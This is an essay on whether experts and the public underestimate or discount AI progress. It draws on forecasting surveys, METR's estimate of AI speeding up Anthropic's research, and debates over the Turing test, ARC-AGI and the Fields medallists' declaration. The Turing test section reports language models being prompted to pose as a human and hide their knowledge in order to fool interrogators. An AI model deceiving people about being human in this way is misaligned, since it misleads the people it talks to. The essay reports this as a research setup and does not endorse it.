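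How researchers judge past progress also depends on how long they have been in the field. A student with four years' experience and a professor with 30 are comparing different periods. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited, so the most experienced researchers are probably under-represented. The researchers' estimates of how far their own areas had come towards human level are more useful because they concern the amount of progress, but there is no agreed measure to check them against.

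People who use AI at work also report rapid change. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiple of 2.5 in March 2027. These estimates imply a gain from AI of about 54% over the past year and another 25% over the next. People who discounted past progress would be unlikely to report a larger gain for the past year than they expected for the next.

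These estimates may be exaggerated. METR looked at some respondents' public work and thought the highest estimates were probably too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that AI can seem to help more than it does. Respondents gave the March 2025 figure from memory a year later, and nobody compared it with what the same people would have said at the time.

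Neither survey covers the general public, where the claim about discounting is most common. In a poll of the public, it would be hard to tell discounting from unfamiliarity, because many people haven't used current systems. Somebody who tried a free chatbot in 2023, found that it made things up and never went back may tell a pollster that AI has hardly improved, without having seen the progress she seems to discount.

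Even people who use AI every day may not notice much of its progress. GPT-4 could already write polite emails in 2023, so three years of progress in mathematics and programming have made little difference to someone who only wants those. If he tells a pollster that AI is "not much better", he is describing his own experience accurately, even though the claim is wrong about AI in general. Before taking such answers as evidence of how people judge the past, a pollster would need at least to ask which systems they have used, when, and for what.

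### A study that would test it directly

None of the studies described here asked people what they had expected of AI in 2020 and checked their answers against a record. Fischhoff and Beyth's method would suit this well, because many of the records exist. *Forecasting AI Progress*, the report on the late-2019 survey, describes recontacting people who had answered in 2016, so some researchers have two sets of forecasts on record. More forecasts are on record from Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament, though the tournament's would test memories of 2022 rather than 2020.

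The researchers would ask these people, without warning, to recall the dates and probabilities they gave, and only then ask what they believe has happened. This order avoids reminding people of the outcome before they try to remember their forecasts. Participants should answer in one sitting, since they could look up many of the old forecasts online. The study should include forecasts that proved too optimistic, such as those for laundry and Angry Birds. If people remember having been more hopeful about everything than they were, they will make the same error about these forecasts, whereas hindsight bias predicts that they will remember having been more doubtful about events that didn't happen.

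That would test memory for expectations. To test discounting, the researchers would also need to ask how good AI was then and how good it is now. They could show people a set of competition problems and ask how many GPT-3 could have solved in 2020 and how many the best system can solve today. Two people might give these answers:

| | GPT-3 in 2020 | Best system now | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record for the MATH benchmark | 5% | Above 90% | More than 85 points |
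| Dora | 50% | 95% | 45 points |
| Emil | 5% | 50% | 45 points |

Dora and Emil would both tell a pollster that AI has improved moderately. Dora remembers the old system as far better than it was, which is consistent with a shifting baseline. Emil remembers it correctly but hasn't kept up with newer systems. The researchers could then show a random half of the participants real answers from GPT-3 and from a current system, and ask everyone again. If shown the answers, both should report more progress, Dora because she has seen how weak the old answers were and Emil because he has seen how good the current ones are.

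Some people might see both sets of answers, agree about the scores and still say that little of importance has changed. They could be discounting the progress, or they could have sound reasons for thinking that competition problems matter little. To tell these apart, the researchers would need to know how important people thought an achievement would be before it happened. They could ask people now how important it would be if AI did various things that it can't yet do, and ask again after it has done some of them. The ratings for things AI still hasn't done would show whether people's ratings change over time even without an achievement.

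If the effect is as small as the average in the 122 hindsight studies, a study like this would need about 130 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Steinhardt's contest had only 60 to 70 participants in all. The 2019 survey had 524, so about half would have to reply again, seven years later, and its organisers would need to have kept a record of who gave which answers. Most members of the public never wrote down what they expected in 2020, so for them researchers can check only the second part, about how good the old systems were.

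## Why specialists might underestimate change

People who follow AI for a living have usually written down their forecasts, and several have published accounts of why they went wrong. They and their critics mention the same few causes: change arrives in small steps, specialists spend their working day on failures, fast trends look unlikely to last, exponential growth is hard to picture, and caution is professionally safe. The evidence for these causes is uneven, and they all fit badly with the fact that the people closest to the newest systems expect more of AI than anyone else.

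### Small steps and daily failures

A researcher who reads about every new model sees the progress since GPT-3 one release at a time. If her idea of normal shifts with each release, as people's idea of normal weather does, she may come to think that AI was always nearly this good. Nobody has tested this on AI researchers, and some of the steps are now too large to miss. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR estimates that this step raised the best model's time horizon at 50% success from about five hours to about 12.

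Engineers who work on a model spend their days on what it gets wrong, because what it gets right no longer needs their attention. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, Axios columnists VandeHei and Allen (2026) offer a similar impression from outside the field, though not a measurement, calling AI underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory.

The New Indian Express reported on a survey of about 9,700 Claude users in *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year*. Workers with at least 15 years' experience thought AI could do about 10 percentage points fewer of their tasks than workers in their first year did. The experienced workers may be judging AI more accurately rather than underestimating it, since they may notice mistakes that beginners miss. They may also have harder jobs.

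Among the American public, people who regularly use AI at work expect more of it than people who have never tried it. Sacher and colleagues asked about eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that 56% of regular users at work expected AI to manage at least seven of the eight by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it. This is some evidence against the idea that seeing AI fail every day lowers expectations much, but it doesn't rule it out, because enthusiasts are more likely to become regular users.

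### Expecting a fast trend to slow

Todd says a big reason for his errors was that, in early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Halfway is a sensible single estimate if you think the two trends are equally likely, but the range around it should include both. On two of Todd's five formal forecasts, AI progress exceeded the top of his range.

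Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how much depends on this choice. On 14 January she predicted what the best model's time horizon at 50% success, as measured by METR, would be at the end of the year. It was then about five hours, and the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. She knew that the recent pace might be faster, so she raised her median a little, to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Two weeks later METR (2026) revised its measurements, which cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The two rows below for the recent trend start from five hours in mid-January and apply those doubling times.

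| Basis | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trend since 2019 | Just under 20 hours |
| Cotra's median in January | 24 hours |
| Trend since 2024, before METR's revision | About 47 hours |
| Trend since 2024, after METR's revision | About 77 hours |
| Cotra's guess in March | More than 100 hours |

Even the slower version of the recent trend was above her 80th percentile, so she had in effect given less than a one-in-five chance that the pace of the previous two years would continue.

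The February estimate for Opus 4.6 was too imprecise to refute Cotra's forecast on its own, because the low end of its range was about where Opus 4.5 had already been. Cotra was more impressed by the results on individual tasks. METR estimated that 19 of its tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of these at least some of the time, including four reliably. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. She doubted that METR, where she now works, could write enough new long tasks to measure the best models at the end of the year, so nobody may ever know exactly how far off her forecast was.

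Forecasters are often right to expect progress to return to its old rate. Those who had just seen the jumps from Minerva and o3 predicted too much for the following year. Todd and Cotra's problem was that two years of faster progress, though a long time in this field, is a short time in which to establish a trend.

### Growth by multiplication

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an invented pollution index that rose from 3 to 148 in five years, nearly tripling each year, and asked what it would be five years later. At the same growth rate, it would reach about 22,000. Nine out of ten people guessed less than half that.

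Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe the mistakes with a simple model in which people multiply, but by much too small a number. They typically use less than a fifth of the true exponent. Someone who used exactly a fifth would predict a pollution index of about 400.

As that paper's title indicates, showing people more of the series didn't help. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made much smaller errors when the series was inverted so that the numbers went down instead of up, though even then only about a quarter of people given numbers extrapolated correctly. A forecaster might therefore do better by extrapolating the falling price of a fixed AI ability than the rising ability that a fixed price buys.

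AI researchers have some protection because they often plot their data on logarithmic scales, where steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people on scatterplots and found that they extrapolated linear trends precisely and with little bias. A calculator can correct the arithmetic of exponential growth, but not a misunderstanding of what is growing. Training in mathematics may also protect people less than one would hope, because they don't notice the error. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer paid participants for accuracy, but the participants still strongly overestimated how accurate they had been.

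These experiments are limited evidence about professional forecasters, because the participants guessed by intuition and a professional usually has a spreadsheet. Cotra's 2020 model correctly compounded its growth rates over decades. Its largest known error was the rate she entered for algorithms, which practice with exponential curves would not have corrected. The bias is more likely to affect quick forecasts, such as those of a panellist with a few minutes for each question. Todd describes his own entries for the LEAP panel as rushed.

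### From 2% to 60%

Todd hadn't fully appreciated that, on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%.

His rule works for low scores but not for high ones, because a score of 64% can't double. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, write that most exponential processes run into a limit, and over long periods an S-shaped (logistic) curve may describe them better. Constant gains in log-odds produce such a curve.

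If the best score on a benchmark rises from 2% to 4% in a year, the odds of success go from 2:98 to 4:96, which multiplies them by about 2.04. If the gain in log-odds is the same every year, the odds keep multiplying by about 2.04 each year.

| Years after the 4% score | Straight line | Score doubles each year | Constant gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 8% | 16% | 15% |
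| 3 | 10% | 32% | 26% |
| 4 | 12% | 64% | 42% |
| 5 | 14% | Impossible (128%) | 60% |

Someone who had drawn the straight line would think AI had suddenly sped up in the third or fourth year, although its pace never changed on the log-odds scale.

FrontierMath scores followed roughly this pattern, but much faster. The best reported score was 2% in late November 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending a straight line through those two points gives about 66% by mid-September 2026, while assuming constant gains in log-odds gives about 87%. AI scored 94% that month. The log-odds forecast would have been much closer than the linear one, but still a little too low.

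This rule of thumb fails in several ways. Low scores are noisy. On a test of 300 questions, 2% means six right answers. If the first model had happened to get nine, the starting score would be 3%, and the same 4% a year later would imply only 9% after three more years, not 26%. On multiple-choice tests, one has to correct for guessing before calculating the odds. Faulty questions can keep scores below 100%. If half of a test's questions are easy and the other half nearly impossible, scores will rise quickly and then barely change for a long time.

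Extending the curve also means assuming that budgets and other drivers of progress keep growing, and that companies don't suddenly start or stop training for that test. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, for example, stalled in 2025 well short of the maximum.

### The price of a bold forecast

There is little direct evidence that professional rewards favour caution, and most of it is anecdotal. When Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, many readers accused him of believing hype from company heads. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw how quickly AI would solve open problems in mathematics, but Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Young academics who saw that response might well have kept similar opinions to themselves.

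Fear for one's reputation is probably not the main cause. If it were, private forecasts should have been much bolder than public ones. AI Impacts doesn't publish names beside its respondents' answers, yet their forecasts for the Millennium problems were still decades too late. Superforecasters could gain money and higher rankings by being accurate, and they also underestimated the pace of progress.

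Caution can also come from experience. In an early 2025 METR experiment, open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI than without it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) later estimated that some of the same developers, with newer tools, took 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). METR thought the true gain could be much higher, because developers and tasks that stood to benefit most had dropped out of the experiment. It also warned that developers' own reports of large speed-ups could be quite unreliable. METR therefore had good reason to be suspicious when AI companies' staff said that AI had transformed their work.

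### The surprise of November 2026

In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that something like this was already happening. He started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

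Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's data and staff, and their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and has depended on growing computing power, so something else would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate. Most of the staff on the project nevertheless came to believe it was happening. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

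The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, was even more surprised. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (If the total is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone gives about 1.7.) Under the most aggressive of their models less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland says his median had been about 2030.

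Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model extended Cotra's, wrote that AI was speeding up research more than he "had realised or expected" (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He had made a bad forecast and had also misjudged the present. The second error is closer to discounting, but Davidson had never seen the company's data and so had nothing to discount.

Mowshowitz disputes that excuse. He points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had publicly put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. He thinks people who changed their forecasts in November were correcting for their earlier failure to believe what the companies had told them.

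Specialists may also have changed their forecasts too much. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and it got only 1.4 when it included all developers' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's warning that Anthropic's progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), OpenAI used a similar measure on its own models and found only a small increase. METR wouldn't be surprised by a total of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that 0.3 increase, its part would be about 1.24, and Greenblatt's forecast would have been correct.

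Outsiders can do little to settle this because so much of the evidence is redacted. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would give other developers a roadmap.

These admissions all come from people who chose to make them. Forecasters who were right, or who found AI duller than they had expected, have less reason to write an article about it. Many of those who did write also work on dangers from AI, and admitting that they underestimated it supports their warnings. Mother Jones describes them as a small world, so they may be repeating one another's reasons. Some have also overestimated progress. Before November, the AI Futures Project had spent months recording that progress was slower than its own scenario had projected.

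### Which insiders?

"Insiders underestimate AI" is true of some insiders and false of others.

| Group | What they see | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | Published research | Far too slow on mathematics, mixed elsewhere |
| Outside specialists (Todd, METR, the AI Futures Project) | Published research, occasionally company data | Often too slow by their own account, but *AI 2027* ran too fast |
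| Company leaders | Unreleased models | Slightly too optimistic, in Todd's scoring |
| Company staff | Unreleased models | Very high expectations, mostly for dates still to come |
| Superforecasters | Published research | Too slow, with the largest errors |
| The public | Released products | Too slow, with the largest errors |

In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a slight majority of Americans also said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Hindsight bias should make people less likely to say this, so the share who were actually surprised by the pace may be higher.

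The best comparison of staff and public expectations is a survey in which Anthropic's staff were more than twice as likely as American adults to expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults were polled in August 2026, and that the public figure rose from 39% to 44% in a separate September survey.

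Staff and the public largely agree about what AI can do now but disagree about how soon that will change. TecnoAndroid reports that about a quarter of each group think a current system could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. Nine in ten staff expect AI to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public think AI will never be able to do it, while at most 2% of staff think so.

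The answers from Anthropic's staff give little support to the idea that familiarity makes people discount progress. The staff see more small steps and more daily failures than almost anyone, yet they rate current AI about as highly as outsiders do and expect far more from the next few years. This doesn't show that they are right. According to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model, and the median answers implied American growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. No large economic effect has appeared so far.

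### Information, money or temperament

Staff at AI companies know things that other people don't, profit if AI succeeds, and chose to work on it. Any of these could explain why they expect so much from it.

METR's visit to Anthropic is the nearest thing to an experiment on the effect of private information, because the same people judged the pace of progress before and after they saw the data. They ended up close to the company's view. But adding unreleased models to the benchmark analysis raised the estimate only from 1.7 to 1.9, and Anthropic had already published the 1.7 figure with its Haiku 5.5 model. Unless the redacted evidence was much stronger, outsiders' lack of trust mattered more than their lack of data.

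Some of the gap in the survey may come from working conditions. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* suggests that Anthropic staff have bigger budgets for AI, can try unreleased models, and are less likely than other Americans to do manual work. Sacher and colleagues found evidence of these differences when they asked how much time AI saves on suitable tasks. 59% of staff said a task took a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work.

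American workers expected AI to be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. The type of job explains only part of this gap. Regular users of AI in computing, engineering and science expected 40%, so comparing staff with people who have similar jobs and use similar tools closes about a quarter of it.

Company leaders have an obvious financial reason to promise a lot about future AI, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its survey. But a company can also have a financial reason to be cautious about its recent progress, since faster research can bring it closer to the warning thresholds in its own safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its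 central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed one of the thresholds.

Temperament is the hardest explanation to separate from the others. Someone who thinks AI will soon change everything is more likely to apply for a job at an AI company, and will then work with colleagues who think the same. At Anthropic, 96% expected AI to manage at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030. Either very good evidence or very selective hiring could produce that much agreement. Superforecasters have been selected for the opposite tendency, since the correct answer to a question about world events is usually that things will go on much as before.

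A survey could distinguish these explanations better than any so far by comparing Anthropic's recruiters and lawyers with the engineers who work on unreleased models, since both groups have money in the company and chose to join it. If private information matters most, the engineers should expect much more progress than the recruiters and lawyers do. The survey could also ask applicants for their forecasts before they were hired and again a year later. The staff's forecast that AI will be able to run and publish a study by 2027 can be checked long before their forecasts about Nobel prizes.

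## Whether milestones are redefined once AI reaches them

Decades before GPT-3, AI researchers complained that people changed a test once a machine had passed it. Pamela McCorduck, author of the early AI history *Machines Who Think*, called this an "odd paradox". Whenever a program solved a problem, people stopped treating that problem as a sign of intelligence, which left AI researchers with the problems they hadn't solved yet. The term "AI effect" originally referred to this pattern.

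The most quoted version of this claim comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* reported his remark as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler later wrote that he had said *intelligence* is whatever machines haven't done yet. Hofstadter's wording is about what people call AI. Reading scanned text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI, and people now think of them as ordinary software. But an engineer who no longer calls a scanner "AI" may admire it as much as ever. Tesler's wording is a more serious charge because it implies that machines could never get credit for intelligence, whatever they did.

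In 2002, Rodney Brooks gave Wired a different explanation. He said that each time researchers work out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people call it just a computation. On this account, people lose respect for an achievement because they understand it, not because a machine did it. Language models should then be harder to dismiss than chess programs, since nobody can explain in detail how they reach their answers. People still dismiss them as "just predicting the next word", which describes how developers train the models but not how the models make their predictions.

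### The argument in steps

To show that people have moved the goalposts, someone has to establish four things:

1. Some people said that a task was a mark of intelligence.
2. A machine did the task.
3. The same people then denied that the task was a mark of intelligence.
4. They had learned nothing relevant in the meantime except that a machine had done it.

Most stories about the AI effect show only that a machine did something and somebody was unimpressed. The Santoro and Monin experiments don't show that people redefine milestones either, because their participants never gave less credit to abilities that machines already had.

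The hardest thing to show is that people learned nothing relevant, because when a machine succeeds at a task, they usually also learn how it did so. If they learn that the task needs less intelligence than they had assumed, it is reasonable for them to change their minds about it.

### Chess

In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that people generally think skilful chess requires thinking. He argued that a machine that played well would therefore force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon still expected a successful chess machine to reveal the core of human intellect.

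Hofstadter is a rare case of someone who went on record about chess both before and after a computer beat the world champion in a game. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In February 1996, IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Deep Blue won a full match the following year.

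Hofstadter reversed his view of chess after learning that a machine could win without general intelligence. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second and could do nothing except play chess. He admitted that his earlier belief was false instead of claiming that he had never thought much of chess, which would have been evasion.

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, was no sceptic, but he was unimpressed too. In 1997 he compared computer chess to a version of genetics in which scientists had spent decades breeding fruit flies for racing. He wanted chess programs to teach researchers how thinking works, and he thought the pursuit of wins had got in the way.

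### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to convince the interrogator that they are human, and then decides which is which. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first solid evidence of a machine passing this three-party version.

The participants were 126 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people recruited through a website for paid research. Each interrogator had five minutes to chat with a person and an AI system side by side, usually exchanging about eight messages in all. The systems included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Some of the language models were told only to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got a "persona" prompt, which described a shy 19-year-old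 who liked video games, used slang and mostly replied in fewer than five words. The table shows how often the interrogator took the machine for the human.

| System | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
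| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person almost three times out of four. Turing had made a weaker prediction, that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. A machine that is mistaken for the human in 30% of games meets that standard, so even GPT-4.5 without a persona met it overall, about 25 years after the date Turing gave.

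Many people deny that passing the Turing test shows intelligence, but few of their reasons are new. Jones and Bergen cite objections from 1964, 1980 and 1981, including the philosopher John Searle's. The complaint that five minutes is too short also predates any machine's success. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass by 2029, and their rules call for two-hour interviews. Showing that someone moved the goalposts would require evidence that they accepted the five-minute test before 2025 and rejected it afterwards.

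The experiment also produced a good reason to doubt the test. GPT-4o could write programs and pass professional exams, yet it did no better than ELIZA. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human. A machine therefore has to hide much of its knowledge. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how humanlike a machine seems and only indirectly measures intelligence.

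*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a later Turing test held in Finnish, which the researchers expected to be harder for a language model. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. That is too few games to rule out that such judges would be right about two-thirds of the time, but the result gives no sign that using Finnish helps them identify the model.

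### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a set of visual puzzles in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Chollet thinks intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so he wanted memorised knowledge to be little help in solving the puzzles. He and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation have since replaced the test twice.

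| Version | Task | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find the rule behind a grid puzzle | Most approaches failed for five years | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with several rules combined | 24% (winner of the 2025 competition, with limited computing) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Explore a game that comes with no instructions | 0.37% (best model at launch in March) | 62.7%, or 99.9% in a different setup (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

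The same people wrote a harder ARC test after machines had improved on the old one, but they kept their rule for choosing puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". When OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version in December 2024, Chollet wrote that general AI will have arrived once nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A new version is consistent with that statement as long as people still find it easy.

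*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the ARC puzzles, reports that panels of experts solved every ARC-AGI-2 task, but that the average individual scored 60%. Claude Opus 5 scores well above that average.

The third version scores efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, defines the score on a level as the number of actions a human player took divided by the number the machine took, squared. If the person needed ten actions and the machine 100, the machine gets 1%. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human standard at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. Someone who took 15 actions where that player took ten would score 44%. People solved all 135 games, but many of those people would have scored far below 100%, so comparing people at 100% with machines below 1% exaggerated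 the gap.

The foundation has also relaxed its rules in AI's favour. Its official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, and the model scored 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI got 38.3% by letting the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material. Chollet replied that settings available to every customer are fair, and that only software written for the benchmark is not allowed.

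Scores still depend heavily on the setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for its standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The 99.9% came from a setup using the provider's own adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter, and that four teams in the annual competition had passed 85% on the benchmark's second version, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner.

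### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration that AI companies' race to solve famous problems harms the subject. The declaration's central claim is that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*).

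This looks like a classic example of the AI effect, although the dates complicate that reading. Mathematicians often win such medals by solving famous problems, and the winners called solving them a proxy in the same week that a machine solved one of the most famous.

William Thurston, also a Fields medallist, had set out the same standard in 1994. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, he wrote that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that they aren't trying to meet a quota of theorems. One of his examples was the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. He thought the proof was controversial because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that the controversy had little to do with whether the proof was correct.

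*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote Thurston's essay out of context. He wrote it to defend his work after Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn criticised him for announcing a great result without publishing a full proof. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's power should be careful about generalising from his own needs. The medallists' standard therefore predates 2026, but mathematicians have never all shared it.

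Thurston died in 2012, and his views don't show what the signatories themselves used to think. At least two of them had stressed human understanding before the Navier–Stokes result. In *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, an article from the IMA, a British mathematical institute, Peter Scholze comments on the Leiden Declaration of June 2026 and calls human understanding the goal of mathematical research. In August, Tao said that generating and checking a proof is not enough if nobody understands it, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). Both men spoke after AI had begun to produce research mathematics, so their remarks are weaker evidence than statements from 2015 would be.

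Tao's opinion of AI companies worsened, but that isn't a change in what he counts as mathematics. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Tao now accused the companies of racing to build powerful AI regardless of its value to society.

The better argument against the medallists is that mathematicians differ in what they value. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) argues that some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others have the opposite priorities. He had described this spectrum in an essay about 25 years earlier. Gowers is a Fields medallist himself, and he didn't want to tell a large share of his colleagues that their temperament was wrong.

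M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, argues more sharply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that universities judge young mathematicians by their publications, and that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for being good at it. In Doğan's view, the profession had long said that it valued understanding but gave jobs and prizes to people who proved things first.

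The declaration's signatories accept that AI can solve major problems. They object to hurried announcements, poor credit for earlier work and the loss of what people learn along the way. In Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compares the machine's proofs to being airdropped on the summit of Everest. These objections aren't really about whether AI is intelligent, and someone who thought AI was a better mathematician than anyone alive could still sign.

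Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, written before the September results, offers a clearer test for future disputes. It grants that AI's discoveries were creative, but says AI had not yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. If mathematicians come to agree that an AI proof contains such a framework, anyone who accepted this standard should say that AI has met it.

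### When a passed test is weak evidence

Those who defend revising a milestone point to why people cared about it. Chess mattered mainly because people thought a machine would need general intelligence to play it well, so playing well is evidence of general intelligence only to the extent that this assumption is true.

If you think a machine with general intelligence would pass some test 90% of the time, and a machine without it only 5% of the time, a pass should multiply your odds that the machine has general intelligence by 18. If you then learn of a narrow method that lets a machine without general intelligence pass 60% of the time, the same pass should multiply your odds by only 1.5, and you can reasonably be less impressed than you expected to be.

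With software that people had written for one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one, so the method was narrow. A high score can also partly reflect preparation for the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. The model nearly quadrupled the previous official record, which the ARC Prize team attributed to better reasoning. But it improved much less on Witness, a private set of similar games, and did worse than its predecessor on one game that combined rules in an unusual way. This is a reason to think the gain is narrower than the score suggests, though it doesn't show that Anthropic trained the model on the actual puzzles.

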